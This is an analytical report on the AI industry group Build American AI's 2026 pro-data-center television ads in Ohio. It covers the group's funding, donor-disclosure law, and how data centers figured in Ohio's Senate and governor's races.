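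Many of the early ads asked viewers for their contact details. Transformer found in Google and Meta data that these ads had been viewed 10 to 12 million times and had cost $500,000 to $600,000 by the beginning of March 2026. More than 500,000 people signed up, at roughly a dollar per name, and Build American AI presented them as "grassroots" advocates. Its leaders later said the list had close to a million names. Brad Carson, who helps lead a rival group that favors stricter AI rules, called it "vaporware."

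Transformer acknowledges that the people on the list are probably real, but clicking on an ad reveals little about how strongly someone supports lighter AI regulation, especially since some of the ads sounded like calls for more regulation. Such a list can still be useful. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, created a nonprofit called Stand With Crypto that graded candidates, organized local chapters and took supporters to the Capitol. Most of its members never became effective organizers, but lobbyists could point to a "crypto voter" instead of a few wealthy executives. Transformer credits much of that strategy to Chris Lehane, now OpenAI's head of global affairs.

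### The August 31 announcement

Build American AI turned from AI regulation to data centers with the campaign it announced on August 31, 2026, for Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Axios reported that the group's roughly $50 million in cash would pay for advertising, research, press work, public education and more grassroots recruitment. The group also planned to expand as state legislatures prepared bills for their 2027 sessions. Its interest in Ohio therefore extended past the election to the legislature, which had failed to agree on new data center rules in June.

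Data centers were already an election issue in all three states. In Kansas, candidates in both parties' primaries for governor had discussed a moratorium. Data centers were a major issue in Wisconsin's race for governor, and OpenAI was planning a $15 billion data center there, according to Moore. In Ohio, the Senate race was a toss-up, and the Senate Republicans' campaign organization was worried about data centers. OpenAI had announced its Pike County campus two weeks earlier. Brockman therefore had a clear business interest in two of the three states, but that doesn't show he paid for ads in either.

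The group was more conciliatory than before, saying data centers "must benefit communities first" and naming Colorado, Georgia and Texas as models. Texas was a surprising choice, since Governor Greg Abbott had recently paused approvals of new grid connections until an audit was finished. Abbott also required data center companies to pay for their own infrastructure, which the group called the right balance. Axios concluded that the industry was betting that voters would accept data centers if companies covered their own costs, paid local taxes and gave communities a choice.

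The group also announced a new super PAC, Building the Future, to support and oppose candidates for state and federal office. Building the Future began running ads in mid-October and spent $2.5 million, according to Citation Needed. Citation Needed lists no contributions to the super PAC, so the money may have come from elsewhere in the network, possibly from Build American AI and its unnamed donors.

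### What the records show about who paid for the Ohio ads

The public record contains one payment from Leading the Future to Build American AI, a $500,000 "donation" on October 9, 2025. That figure comes from the super PAC's filing, although NOTUS' wording could be read to mean that the nonprofit received $5 million. By that date, all of Leading the Future's money had come from Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans and Perplexity, apart from about $16,000 in interest, so their money helped to start Build American AI.

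The donation can't have paid for much of the Ohio ads, which began 11 months later and cost at least $2.54 million, five times the donation. In the meantime, the nonprofit spent at least the amount of the donation collecting names.

Could the super PAC have given the nonprofit much more in 2026? Its balances make that unlikely, at least through June:

1. By March 31, Leading the Future had spent $24.39 million since its founding. Its two affiliates had received $20 million of this, which leaves $4.39 million for everything else, including consultants, lawyers and any gifts to Build American AI.
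2. From April to June it gave the affiliates another $20 million. Its balance fell by slightly less than that, from $51.14 million to $31.5 million, so there was almost no room for another large payment.
3. Even if it had given Build American AI all of the remaining $31.5 million in July and August, the nonprofit would have received at most about $36 million from it in total.

Build American AI said it had about $50 million on August 31, after almost a year of spending, so at least $14 million must have come from sources other than Leading the Future. I think the true amount was much higher. The network's cash at the end of 2025 also suggests this. In January the network said it had held $70 million, but only about $50 million of that was in its three super PACs. The other $20 million was presumably in its nonprofits.

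Nobody has shown who gave that money. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans are plausible donors, since they paid for nearly everything else in the network. But technology companies that operate data centers in Ohio also had a motive, and a nonprofit would let them support an unpopular cause without being publicly named. Transformer said it was unknown whether any AI executives or companies had given to the nonprofit directly.

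DeSmog accurately describes the donors as "reportedly linked" to the Ohio campaign. They financed the super PAC, and journalists have described the nonprofit as its offshoot or, in Politico's word, its "subsidiary." The records don't show that Andreessen or Brockman funded the Ohio ads. Moore's article comes closer to saying so when it calls the nonprofit "backed by" Andreessen and OpenAI's president. The $500,000 donation supports that description of the nonprofit but doesn't show who paid for the ads.

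There is also little evidence about direct gifts to the Senate candidates. An obscure website, fromeach, ran the headline *Super PAC answers Marc Andreessen's donations to Husted* (2026), which gives no amount. I would treat the donations as unconfirmed until someone matches them to an FEC record. No similar report has surfaced of any of these donors giving to Brown. Federal law limited an individual's gift to a candidate's campaign to $3,500 per election in 2026, so even the largest legal donation would have been tiny next to the cost of the ads, though it would have been a more direct sign of whom the donor wanted to win.

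### The argument over disclosure

The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that a handful of companies and investors are using their wealth to drown out the public on a subject in which they have a direct financial interest. By its count, AI companies and individuals including Andreessen, Horowitz, Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, have given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and nonprofits. It calls for donor disclosure rules that make it easier to "follow the money," and ultimately for an end to unlimited election spending by corporations and billionaires.

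A more modest argument calls for disclosure without limits on spending. Viewers who hear that data centers created 95,000 jobs can better judge the claim if they know whether the ad's funder would profit from building more of them. The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), upholding disclosure in federal campaigns partly because it helps voters evaluate candidates. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Court freed corporations to spend on elections but voted eight to one to uphold disclosure rules, citing the public's interest in knowing "who is speaking about a candidate shortly before an election."

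A later case resembles the "Call Senator Husted" version of the Ohio spot. The Independence Institute, a Colorado nonprofit, wanted to run a radio ad asking the state's two senators, one of whom was up for re-election, to support a criminal sentencing bill. The group argued that it should not have to name donors for a genuine issue ad, but a federal court disagreed, and the Supreme Court affirmed that ruling in 2017. The decision doesn't settle what the law could require for the ad that actually aired in Ohio, because that ad named no candidate.

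Supporters of donor privacy base their argument on *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), in which the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama obtain the civil rights group's membership lists because members whose names had become public had lost jobs and faced threats. In *Brown v. Socialist Workers '74 Campaign Committee* (1982), the court exempted a small Ohio party from the state's disclosure law after seeing evidence that its supporters had been harassed.

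Another Ohio case is closer to a dispute over data centers. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets opposing a school tax in Westerville, a suburb of Columbus. Some were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers," and the Ohio Elections Commission fined her $100. The Supreme Court ruled for her in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), treating anonymous political argument as an honorable tradition that protects people with unpopular views. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court struck down a California rule that required charities to report their major donors to the state. California had promised to keep the names confidential but had accidentally published nearly 2,000 of the donor forms.

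These rulings leave it unclear whether courts would uphold a disclosure law that covered Build American AI's ads. The cases upholding disclosure mostly concern ads about candidates. McIntyre's leaflets, like the Ohio ad, addressed a public question, but she was one person working on a small scale, and the court distinguished her case from rules on large campaign spending.

In practice, the privacy argument is weak for the network's largest known donors. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans have already publicly given $75 million to a super PAC, so being named again would add little risk. The argument is stronger for someone like a local building contractor who might lose customers over a $1,000 donation if three-quarters of the town's voters oppose a data center. A high reporting threshold could protect the contractor and still identify anyone who paid for a large part of a $2.54 million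 campaign.

Such a law would have to treat the industry's opponents the same way. Public First Action, the nonprofit that Carson helps lead, campaigns for stricter AI rules and describes its work as a fight against "Big Tech." When Transformer examined the two groups in early 2026, Public First Action's only disclosed donor was Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

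## Data centers in Ohio's Senate and governor's races, July to October 2026

Ohio's Senate candidates paid little attention to data centers in 2025. Two weeks before the 2026 vote, Gearino (2026) reported in *‘Pitchfork Populism’ Over Data Centers Rattles Ohio’s U.S. Senate Race* that they had become a major issue in a race that could decide control of Congress. Much of the change came in July 2026, when Sherrod Brown began attacking Jon Husted on television over data centers.

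### Brown's three July ads

Brown's first ad about data centers began in early July, according to *Data centers heat up Ohio Senate race* (Cama, 2026). The narrator said Husted had "been called the face of data centers in Ohio." *How Will Data Centers Affect Ohio's Elections?* (Downs, 2026) points out that the news site Cleveland.com had used the phrase in March. Brown also accused Husted of cutting "sweetheart tax deals" and rushing approvals while residents' electricity bills exploded. The ad ended with a question about whom Husted was really working for. Signal Ohio noted that Brown used the ad only to attack and didn't tell viewers what he would do differently.

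Two more ads followed on July 20, according to *Sherrod Brown aims to court anti-data center voters* (Parks, 2026). Sivaraman's *Ohio U.S. Senate candidates offer contrasting visions for data centers* gives the fullest account of all three ads. Two of the three criticized Husted's support for tax breaks, and in the other Brown promised to make data centers pay the full cost of their electricity. Brown's side later accused Husted of giving companies "over $2.5 billion in out of control tax breaks" and of raising electric bills by thousands of dollars, according to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers*.

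Days before the first ad, Brown had instead blamed those bills on House Bill 6, a 2019 energy law at the center of a federal corruption case. He posted on July 1 that rates had risen $663 a year since the law passed. Experts told PolitiFact that the law was one factor but that supply costs, which data centers help push up, mattered more.

### What Brown proposed, and his own record

Brown wanted Ohio to end its tax breaks for data centers. He also said the companies should treat and recirculate their water, developers should be more open about new projects, and each community should decide whether to allow one. He took no position on a moratorium and didn't respond when Sivaraman asked him about the conditional one that his party's candidate for governor had proposed.

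A senator could do little about most of this, because state and local governments decide the tax breaks and zoning. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told NPR that the federal government has no real role in permitting data centers. Brown's ads were therefore mainly about Husted's past decisions and loyalties.

Brown had once welcomed the industry too. In 2010 he secured $2.8 million for a research center near Dayton to develop water cooling for large data centers, and in 2015 he issued a press release celebrating Amazon's arrival in New Albany. Husted's campaign and the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, publicized the 2015 press release. "Sherrod Brown had three decades in Congress to lead on this issue," Husted's spokeswoman, Amy Natoce, told Downs.

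The attack also risked alienating construction unions, whose members build data centers. Dorsey Hager, who leads the building trades council in central Ohio, estimated that data centers provided at least 40% of its members' work hours. The Ohio AFL-CIO, the state's main labor federation, supported Brown, but its president defended data centers because of the jobs. The Cleveland building trades council endorsed Husted, and ACT Ohio, the building trades' statewide political organization, was neutral in the Senate race when the first ad came out. David Niven, a University of Cincinnati political scientist and former Democratic speechwriter, told Signal Ohio that Brown had decided he would rather win than keep following the unions' agenda.

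### Husted's record, his bill and his reply

Husted was lieutenant governor from 2019 to 2025 and promoted data centers for most of that time. A month after he took office, Google announced a $600 million project in New Albany, with a reported 15-year sales tax break worth $43.5 million. Husted said the project strengthened the case that Ohio was "becoming the tech capital of the Midwest." He publicized a $7.8 billion Amazon investment in June 2023 and another $2.3 billion from Google a year later.

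Husted did not create the tax break, however. The legislature passed it in 2011, and Amazon's first deal and Meta's 40-year deal predate his time as lieutenant governor. Brown told the Statehouse News Bureau that Husted was "the point man" for 230 or 240 new data centers. That describes his public role better than his legal powers, since the Ohio Tax Credit Authority approves each exemption.

Husted kept defending the industry when the ads began. "If you're connected to a wire, you're using the data center," he said on a conservative podcast on July 22, adding that "when we look in the mirror, we are the problem." Brown's campaign manager later accused Husted of blaming families for their utility rates, possibly because of this remark.

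By then Husted had introduced the Ratepayer Protection Act, which he announced on July 20. Sivaraman reports that he introduced it one day after Brown released an ad. The timing alone doesn't show that Brown prompted the bill, because Husted had attended a White House event on the same subject in March, and two House members, one from each party, had a companion bill.

The bill is weaker than its name suggests. It would require states to consider new standards for connecting customers that need 100 megawatts or more, according to Jon Husted's Senate office's *Husted leads bill to protect Americans from footing the bill* (2026). States would not have to adopt them. The suggested standards have two parts:

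- **Upgrade costs:** The customer would pay the full added cost of grid upgrades over a long period, even if it later used less power or left.
- **Financial guarantees:** The customer would provide assurances that it could pay for the power plants, lines and other equipment built to serve it.

AEP Ohio's tariff already imposed similar duties on data centers in its territory, starting at 25 megawatts rather than 100. Experts told Sivaraman that state commissions and regional grid operators hold most of the power to lower bills and that a federal law would change little. Natoce told Downs that the bill would require companies to pay for their power and return excess electricity to the grid, but Husted's office had described standards for states to consider and had not mentioned returning electricity.

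Husted changed his position more clearly on taxes. In late July he said Ohio should stop awarding the sales tax break for new data centers, a break he had once fiercely backed, according to WYSU's *Ohio’s US Senate candidates recalibrate their stances on data centers* (2026). He also said the companies have "earned that backlash," criticizing them for explaining their benefits badly and not offering to cover nearby residents' energy bills.

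When Spectrum News asked about the apparent change, Husted replied, "It's not really a shift." He said he had always held the companies accountable by making them pay local property taxes, and pointed to his efforts to have them hire locally. He did not mention the sales tax exemption, on which his position did shift. He was more consistent on federal power, arguing throughout that local governments and residents should decide where data centers go.

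Husted was not running ads about data centers when NPR examined the race's advertising, so voters who saw Senate campaign ads on the subject were mostly hearing Brown's side.

### The Republican memo of August 18

The National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the campaign organization of Senate Republicans, addressed a memo dated August 18 and titled "Ohio Data Center Risk" to AI companies. The committee called the Senate race a "dead heat" and data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck," and wrote that Brown was attacking data centers "because it works." Axios reported on the memo the next day.

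The committee based its "dead heat" claim on private polling, according to ABC News' *Backlash to data centers could cost GOP a Senate seat in Ohio* (2026). Public polls offer less support for the committee's claim about Brown's ads. Fox News polls had Brown ahead by 8 points at the start of June, before the ads, and by 8 again in August, after they had run for about a month. The ads may still have offset other attacks on Brown, or persuaded people who already planned to vote for him.

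The committee's memo also claimed that Americans preferred, by "overwhelming margins," a Republican who would allow data centers only where local voters approved them and the companies paid for their own utilities. The alternative it described was a Democrat who wanted to stop construction altogether and would make the United States lose the AI race to China. Neither description fit the Ohio Senate race very well. Brown had not called for a halt to construction and, like Husted, wanted communities to decide. Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican nominee for governor, had just proposed stopping all new projects.

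The committee told the companies that campaigns and parties "cannot fix the toxic brand of an entire segment of the economy." It said the companies had to explain "who benefits, who pays, and why a community should want one." It warned that if Husted lost and data centers got the blame, politicians around the country "will not go near the next one," and that unless public opinion improved quickly, the campaign against data centers would "expand far beyond Ohio."

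The NRSC had an interest in making the danger sound serious, since Husted would benefit if the companies spent money on the problem. Signal Ohio obtained the memo independently, and its article *Data centers are animating Ohio politics* said the memo appeared to be a call for the technology industry to start paying. Patrick Eisenhauer, Brown's campaign manager, said Husted was "begging his special-interest buddies and corporate friends" to rescue his campaign. On the day the memo became public, President Trump said data centers could use "a little public relations help," but still urged local leaders to welcome them.

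### Whether the memo led to the Build American AI campaign

Build American AI announced its three-state campaign on August 31, 13 days after the date on the memo. No evidence has emerged that the memo prompted it, or that the group discussed its plans with the NRSC or Husted's campaign. ABC News described the memo's recipients only as AI companies operating in Ohio.

Some public facts make a connection plausible. The NRSC asked the industry to improve the reputation of data centers, and the group bought ads that promoted them. The group's emphasis on benefits to communities resembles the committee's advice. But candidates in both parties, including Husted, were already saying that communities should benefit, and from August 19 onward anyone could read about the memo.

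Other facts suggest a separate origin. Axios's article on the memo reported that technology companies were already scrambling to organize media campaigns, though it didn't name Build American AI. The group's plans also went beyond saving Husted's seat, extending to other states and past the election. Correspondence between the organizations, or testimony from someone involved, could settle the question.

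The ads could have helped Husted even without any contact. Brown had argued that voters should reject Husted for supporting data centers, so an ad that improved data centers' reputation would also have weakened Brown's argument.

### Polls of the Senate race

WYSU's *New poll shows races for Ohio governor and U.S. Senate* (2026) reports that Husted led by 3 points in April, within the margin of error. Brown led in every later poll in the table below. The June sample comes from Fox News' *Ohio Senate and Governor* (2026), and the August result from the Washington Examiner's *Sherrod Brown leads Jon Husted in Ohio Senate poll*. The autumn figures come from Marist Poll's *Midterm Elections in Ohio, September 2026* (2026); Goddard's *Brown Leads Husted in Ohio Senate Race* (2026), for the Suffolk University poll; and Political Wire's *Sherrod Brown Holds Small Lead in Ohio Senate Race* (2026),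 for the New York Times and Siena poll. The CNN figures come from Political Wire's *Sherrod Brown Leads in Ohio Senate Race* (2026), and the last Fox figures from a Political Wire post of the same title published on October 21.

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Sample | Brown | Husted | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | May 28–June 1 | 1,015 registered voters | 8 points ahead | – | – |
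| Fox News | Mid-August | Voters | 53% | 45% | – |
| Marist | September 24–27 | 1,298 registered voters | 51% | 43% | ±3.8 |
| USA Today/Suffolk | Published September 30 | Likely voters | 47% | 44% | ±4.4 |
| New York Times/Siena | Published October 3 | Likely voters | 49% | 46% | – |
| CNN | Published October 8 | Likely voters | 49% | 43% | ±4.5 |
| Fox News | Published October 21 | Likely voters | 52% | 47% | ±2 |

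The margins of error apply to each candidate's share. The uncertainty in the gap between two candidates is roughly twice as large, because a sample with too many Brown voters usually has too few Husted voters. Brown's leads in the Marist and October Fox polls were outside this doubled margin, and his leads in the Suffolk and CNN polls were inside it. A sample the size of Fox's in June has a margin of about 3 points for each candidate, so an 8-point lead would also be outside the doubled margin. Bowling Green State University's October poll also found Brown narrowly ahead, by more than in its previous poll.

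Brown's lead in the Fox polls fell from 8 points in August to 5 in October. The October poll covered likely voters, while Fox's June poll covered all registered voters, which could explain part of the difference. The 3-point drop is also small enough to be chance.

### Ramaswamy and Acton

Both major candidates for governor went further than Brown or Husted. Amy Acton, the Democrat and a former director of the Ohio Department of Health, proposed a "conditional moratorium" in July. Data centers would have to pay all their utility costs, use only union labor, operate openly, support local communities and follow Ohio's environmental standards. She also wanted to direct them to former industrial areas and limit their tax incentives.

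Ramaswamy, a biotechnology entrepreneur who ran for president in 2024, repeatedly called the data center boom "a good thing" in 2025. In early August 2026 he released an "Ohioans-first data center pledge" and wrote, "I'm not 'pro-data center.' I'm pro-Ohio." He promised an executive order to halt approvals of new projects until the legislature passed a law with his conditions. The law would give people living near a data center free electricity and lower property taxes, and would require the data center to meet all air and water standards.

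The moratorium proposed by Ramaswamy, the Republican, was stricter than Acton's, at least at first. Acton's plan appears to let a project proceed if the developer agrees to pay all its power costs, hire only union workers and build on an old factory site, and the project meets her other conditions. Ramaswamy's order would stop the same project until lawmakers acted, and Ohio's legislature had failed to pass much milder rules in June.

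In an interview on September 3, Ramaswamy said the order he would sign on his first day would require new data centers to generate their own power and large ones to sell any excess at a set price under a long-term contract. WYSU's *Republican candidate for Ohio governor expands on property tax rollback* (2026) described both candidates as somewhat vague on specifics. Neither candidate satisfied Austin Baurichter, a lawyer who volunteers for Conserve Ohio, the group behind the proposed constitutional amendment. He told Sivaraman that anything less than a full 12-month moratorium fell short of what Ohioans were asking for.

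Acton attacked Ramaswamy's credibility more than his plan. When she released her own plan, she said Ohio couldn't trust him to protect communities from "his fellow big-tech billionaires," Keith reported. Ramaswamy said he had played no part in past projects. After one of his town halls in August, the Ohio Register, a conservative website, wrote that he "took it on the chin a few times" and that he had acknowledged his views had changed considerably since spring 2025.

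The governor's race was closer than the Senate race in some polls. Acton led by 6 points in Marist's September survey and by 8 in CNN's, but only by 50% to 48% in the October Fox poll. In the last full week of October, both candidates launched new ads about each other's positions on data centers, according to *Candidates for Ohio governor focus on data centers* (Ingles, 2026).

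## The television ads of September and October 2026

Build American AI's own television campaign in Ohio had apparently ended by the time Acton and Ramaswamy launched their late-October ads. In the broadcasters' records that Donnelly and Takver examined, the group's first ads ran on Labor Day, September 7, and its last on October 21, 13 days before the election. The orders totaled at least $2.54 million across at least 16 stations.

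### How the $2.54 million adds up

To reach a total like this, a reporter searches the stations' public files for the buyer's name and adds up the orders. Stations post a new version of an order when the buyer changes the schedule, so counting both versions makes the total too high. The final price can also be lower than the order, because a station that drops a spot usually owes the buyer a replacement or a credit. Donnelly and Takver write that the group "ordered" the ads, and the $2.54 million is best understood as the value of the orders they found.

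The group almost certainly spent more than $2.54 million on its Ohio ads. That figure comes from the FCC's files, which don't cover websites or streaming services, and it leaves out the cost of making the ads. Google's public ad archive contains the same spot, so the group must also have paid Google to show it, probably on YouTube.

A count of ad spending can miss a large part of a purchase if stations post the paperwork late. Signal Cleveland's *Pro Ramaswamy super PAC opens Ohios 2026 political ad season* describes an example from more than a year before the election. An advertising firm had counted at least $482,000 of airtime reserved in four Ohio cities by V-PAC, a super PAC supporting Ramaswamy. That was about a sixth of the $3 million in planned spending reported by NBC News. But V-PAC's ads had not yet started. DeSmog published 12 days after the last Ohio ad it found, when stations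 had had time to post most of the orders, so its count probably missed much less.

The reporters also totaled the group's orders for September 7 to October 24 in the other two states it had chosen. The last column below shows each total divided by the state's 2020 census population.

| State | Orders found | Per resident |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | $2.54 million | 22 cents |
| Wisconsin | $1.5 million | 25 cents |
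| Kansas | $1.1 million | 37 cents |

These total $5.14 million, about a tenth of the cash the group said it had on August 31. Jesse Hunt, its head of communications, confirmed to DeSmog that it was spending over $5 million in the three states but didn't comment on the exact amounts. The close match makes a large counting error unlikely, but it is a weak check on the Ohio figure because an overcount in one state could offset an undercount in another. "Over $5 million" also has no upper limit, and Hunt didn't specify whether it included online ads.

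### What viewers heard

In the ad that Donnelly and Takver quote most fully, the group replaces the usual picture of servers with one of skilled workers and gives its figures for investment and jobs. It then promises a future "built by American workers right here in Ohio" rather than by politicians or special interests.

The speaker is identified only as "we." Television ads have to identify their sponsor, but most viewers would have learned little about who was paying from the name Build American AI. A nonprofit tied to an industry's super PAC is itself a special interest by most definitions.

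None of the quoted lines mentions electricity bills, tax breaks or water. Brown's July ads were about bills and tax breaks. In Gallup's polling, opponents most often mentioned the use of resources, while supporters mostly mentioned jobs. The ad therefore repeated an argument supporters already accepted and didn't answer opponents' main complaint. That could still make sense if the group was trying to reach undecided people, since about a quarter of respondents in Annenberg's summer survey neither supported nor opposed local construction.

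The ad's omission of costs is still surprising, because Build American AI had endorsed making companies pay for what they consume in August. The group ran more than one ad in Ohio, and another may have covered costs.

The tone was milder than President Trump's. On the day the group announced its campaign, Axios' *Let data reign* (2026) quoted a post in which Trump wrote that communities would refuse data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor." The post annoyed and confused some of his supporters. Axios contrasted it with the industry's "far more disciplined" effort to persuade skeptics, and the Ohio script fits that description. The quoted lines don't criticize opponents of data centers, and they omit the talk of beating China found in the group's earlier ads.

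### How large the campaign was

AdImpact, which tracks political advertising, counted $173 million spent on data center ads nationwide in the 2026 general election. *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) published the figures on October 31. Democrats had spent $140 million, Republicans $28 million and independents $5 million. In Ohio, Democrats had spent nearly $28 million and Republicans nothing.

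Compared with these sums, the Build American AI purchase was small:

| Spending on data center ads | Amount | Multiple of the Ohio purchase |
|---|---|---|
| All campaigns and outside groups, nationwide | $173 million | 68 |
| Democrats in Ohio | Nearly $28 million | 11 |
| Both parties in one state legislative race near Philadelphia | Over $4 million | 1.6 |
| Build American AI in Ohio | $2.54 million | 1 |

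The Ohio ads ran for 45 days, including the first and last. Spending averaged about $56,000 a day statewide. The average for each of the 16 stations was about $159,000 over the full run, or $3,500 a day. Actual spending per station must have varied widely, since airtime costs far more in Cleveland or Columbus than in a small market.

The ads probably aired fewer than 5,000 times, but this is a rough estimate, and an exact count would have to come from the stations' invoices. MediaPost's *Midterm Spending Surges For Ads Targeting Candidates Supporting Data Centers* cites AdImpact figures of 15,000 airings of data center ads for $7.6 million by about the start of September, or just over $500 each. At that price, $2.54 million would buy about 5,000 airings, or seven a day on each of 16 stations. The true number was probably lower because airtime costs more in September and October, when many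 campaigns are competing for it.

Build American AI also paid more than Brown did for the same airtime. In the 60 days before a general election, federal law requires stations to charge candidates their lowest rate, but outside groups pay market rates. The discount doesn't apply to the super PACs that also attacked Husted.

The ratio of 11 to 1 also depends on what AdImpact counts as a data center ad, which Otterbein and Thompson don't explain. Earlier counts from the same firm's data differed widely. MediaPost's total was $7.6 million, 73% of it Democratic. NPR's analysis, republished by MPR News, found more than $45 million from January to August, divided almost evenly between the parties. NPR included primaries and any ad that mentioned data centers. One of its examples, a $634,795 ad for a Democrat in Wisconsin, promised to lower costs, make housing affordable and stop data centers from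 raising energy bills. If AdImpact counted Ohio ads this way, part of the $28 million paid for messages about other subjects. Build American AI's ads, however, appear to have been entirely about data centers.

The $28 million also includes ads outside the Senate race. AdImpact's *2026 ad messaging snapshot the quiet boom in data center ads* quotes an ad in which Marcy Kaptur, a Democratic congresswoman from Toledo, accused her opponent of approving $2 billion more for data centers and promised never to give them tax breaks. Brown was the largest advertiser in that snapshot, at $2.4 million. Build American AI later spent slightly more than that in six weeks, which by late-summer standards would have made it one of the country's biggest advertisers on data centers.

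Democratic spending then rose so quickly that Build American AI's ads were only a small part of the ads Ohioans saw. If the two AdImpact counts are comparable, and Brown accounted for most of the early spending in Ohio, Democrats spent roughly $25 million there in September and October. That is about $420,000 a day, more than seven times the group's daily average.

### Why AdImpact found no positive ads

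AdImpact told Axios that it could not identify any ad that made an overtly positive case for data centers. But DeSmog found that Build American AI had by then been running such ads in three states for weeks. DeSmog's finding is better supported, because DeSmog relied on the stations' own records and quoted an ad that anyone can watch in Google's archive.

The most likely explanation is that AdImpact was looking only at ads connected to particular races. MediaPost describes the advertisers in the firm's count as "candidates and political groups," and NPR's analysis of the firm's data sorted the ads into contests for governor, the House and the Senate. An ad that names no candidate fits none of these categories. The firm's answer also omitted positive television ads by the Data Center Coalition's affiliates in Virginia, Pennsylvania and North Carolina, which named no candidates either. Several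 omissions of the same kind suggest that the firm excluded such ads by rule rather than missing them by accident.

AdImpact may instead have had the ads in its database without its staff finding them. Axios might have caught the problem, since it had been the first to report Build American AI's plans two months earlier.

If the $173 million leaves out the group's ads, adding the $5.14 million from the three states would raise the national total by only 3%. The addition would matter more for Ohio, where about one dollar in 12 spent on data center ads would have gone to promoting data centers. A reader who knew only the AdImpact figures would have concluded that nobody in the state was promoting them on television.

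The $5 million that AdImpact attributes to independents is close to Build American AI's three-state total, but the similarity is probably a coincidence. If AdImpact had included the group in that figure, it would have known of at least one positive ad. NPR's analysis also found some independent spending by August, before the group's data center ads began.

AdImpact's figure of zero for Ohio Republicans is also doubtful because Ingles reported on October 26, five days before Axios published the figure, that Ramaswamy had launched an ad about Acton's position on data centers. AdImpact's data may have ended before the ad first aired, or Ramaswamy may have run it only online. The figure is still roughly right for most of the campaign, when Democrats did nearly all of the advertising on data centers.

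### Connected Ohio

Ohioans also saw ads from Connected Ohio, a nonprofit set up by the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association. *Pro-data center industry group behind ad campaign in Oregon, six other states* (Baumhardt, 2026) identified Connected Ohio as one of seven groups running nearly identical ads under local names, such as Oregon Connects and Texas Connects.

The Oregon version lasts 30 seconds. Over pictures of a family cooking, a nurse and a business owner, a woman says data centers are investing billions in clean energy and creating well-paid jobs. She ends by saying they are "committed to paying their costs, so Oregon families don't." The ads in the other states are almost the same and end with similar lines. The coalition therefore addressed the complaint about electricity bills, which the quoted Build American AI script left out. Mike Jacobs, an energy analyst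 at the Union of Concerned Scientists whom Moore quotes, disputes the coalition's promise. He says most arrangements brought to regulators don't cover the cost of new power plants.

Connected Ohio also ran text on Facebook that credited data centers with "supporting 84,000 jobs," according to Signal Ohio. Build American AI, whose campaign ran within a few months of Connected Ohio's, gave a higher figure and made a stronger claim, saying that data centers had "created" over 95,000 jobs.

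The coalition's television spending varied widely by state. In the month before Baumhardt's July 28 article, North Carolina Connects paid nearly $370,000 for more than 740 ads, while FCC data showed no television spending in Ohio. Moore's review of the network's YouTube ads, which had nearly 54 million views, covered five states but not Ohio. The only available figure for Connected Ohio is about $10,000 spent on Facebook since May 23, roughly 1/250 of Build American AI's television orders. Connected Ohio may have spent more in the autumn, or on platforms that nobody counted.

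Josh Levi, the coalition's president, says that Connected Ohio exists to educate the public and doesn't endorse candidates or take part in campaigns. Representatives of the sister group Levi registered in Oregon wouldn't tell Baumhardt who paid for the ads. The coalition had about $4.6 million in operating revenue in 2024 and spent just over $250,000 on advertising, so the larger 2026 campaign probably needed new money from the coalition's members or someone else.

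### One investigation, published twice

Nearly everything known about the Ohio purchase comes from Donnelly and Takver's DeSmog article. Truthdig republished it on election day under a new headline, *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026), so the Truthdig version adds no independent support for the figures.

The original DeSmog article is fairly strong evidence for what it covers. Readers can recalculate its main finding from the records, the ad is available to watch, and the group's own spokesperson confirmed the rough size of the three-state campaign. DeSmog campaigns against what it considers misinformation about climate and energy, so its choice of subject and emphasis is unlikely to be neutral, but that has little bearing on the total. The article makes a small error in calling the FCC records the group's filings. The stations post them, which makes them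 more useful as evidence because the stations sell the airtime and have no stake in the argument over data centers.

The article appeared on Monday, the day before the election. Early voting had begun in October, so many Ohioans had already cast their ballots. Stations must post ad orders promptly, so a reporter could have found individual orders earlier, but could not have published a full total until the ads stopped running.

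### Whether the ads were election spending

DeSmog described the ads in its headline as an attempt "to Influence Ohio Election," but noted in the article that they endorsed neither Senate candidate. The group behind the ads had told Axios on August 31 that it was focusing "for now" on issues and not specific races.

Legally, the spending was clearly neither an independent expenditure nor an electioneering communication. But the timing supports DeSmog's view that the group wanted to affect the result. The ads began on Labor Day, the traditional start of the autumn campaign, when airtime was becoming expensive. If the group had cared only about the bills that legislatures would take up in 2027, it could have waited until after the election and paid much less. It also announced a new super PAC on the same day as the issue campaign. By September, anyone following the Ohio race would have known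 that favorable publicity for data centers could help Husted.

Other evidence suggests the campaign was not mainly an effort to elect Husted or Republicans in general. The group spent less per resident in Ohio than in Wisconsin or Kansas. Differences in the price of airtime could explain some of that, but a group trying to save one Senate seat would have had a reason to spend more in Ohio. The pro-data-center group spent roughly a twentieth of its about $50 million there. The Ohio orders that DeSmog found also ended almost two weeks before election day, although campaigns usually advertise most heavily just before the vote.

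The politics of data centers also differed among the three states. In Wisconsin, the Republican candidate for governor, Tom Tiffany, ran an ad calling his opponent "Data center David Crowley" and warning of dry lakes and paved-over farms, AdImpact reported. Ads in Kansas promoted a Republican, Ty Masterson, as a check on data centers, according to MPR News. Favorable publicity for data centers would have weakened a Democrat's attack in Ohio and a Republican's in Wisconsin, so a group that wanted to help one party would have avoided it.

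The distinction between issues and races was also not very clear in 2026, because Ohioans were about to elect the governor and legislature that would decide the future of the sales tax exemption. A campaign to make data centers more popular before the 2027 session could change who won or persuade the winners that supporting the industry was safe, and the group's public plans were consistent with both.

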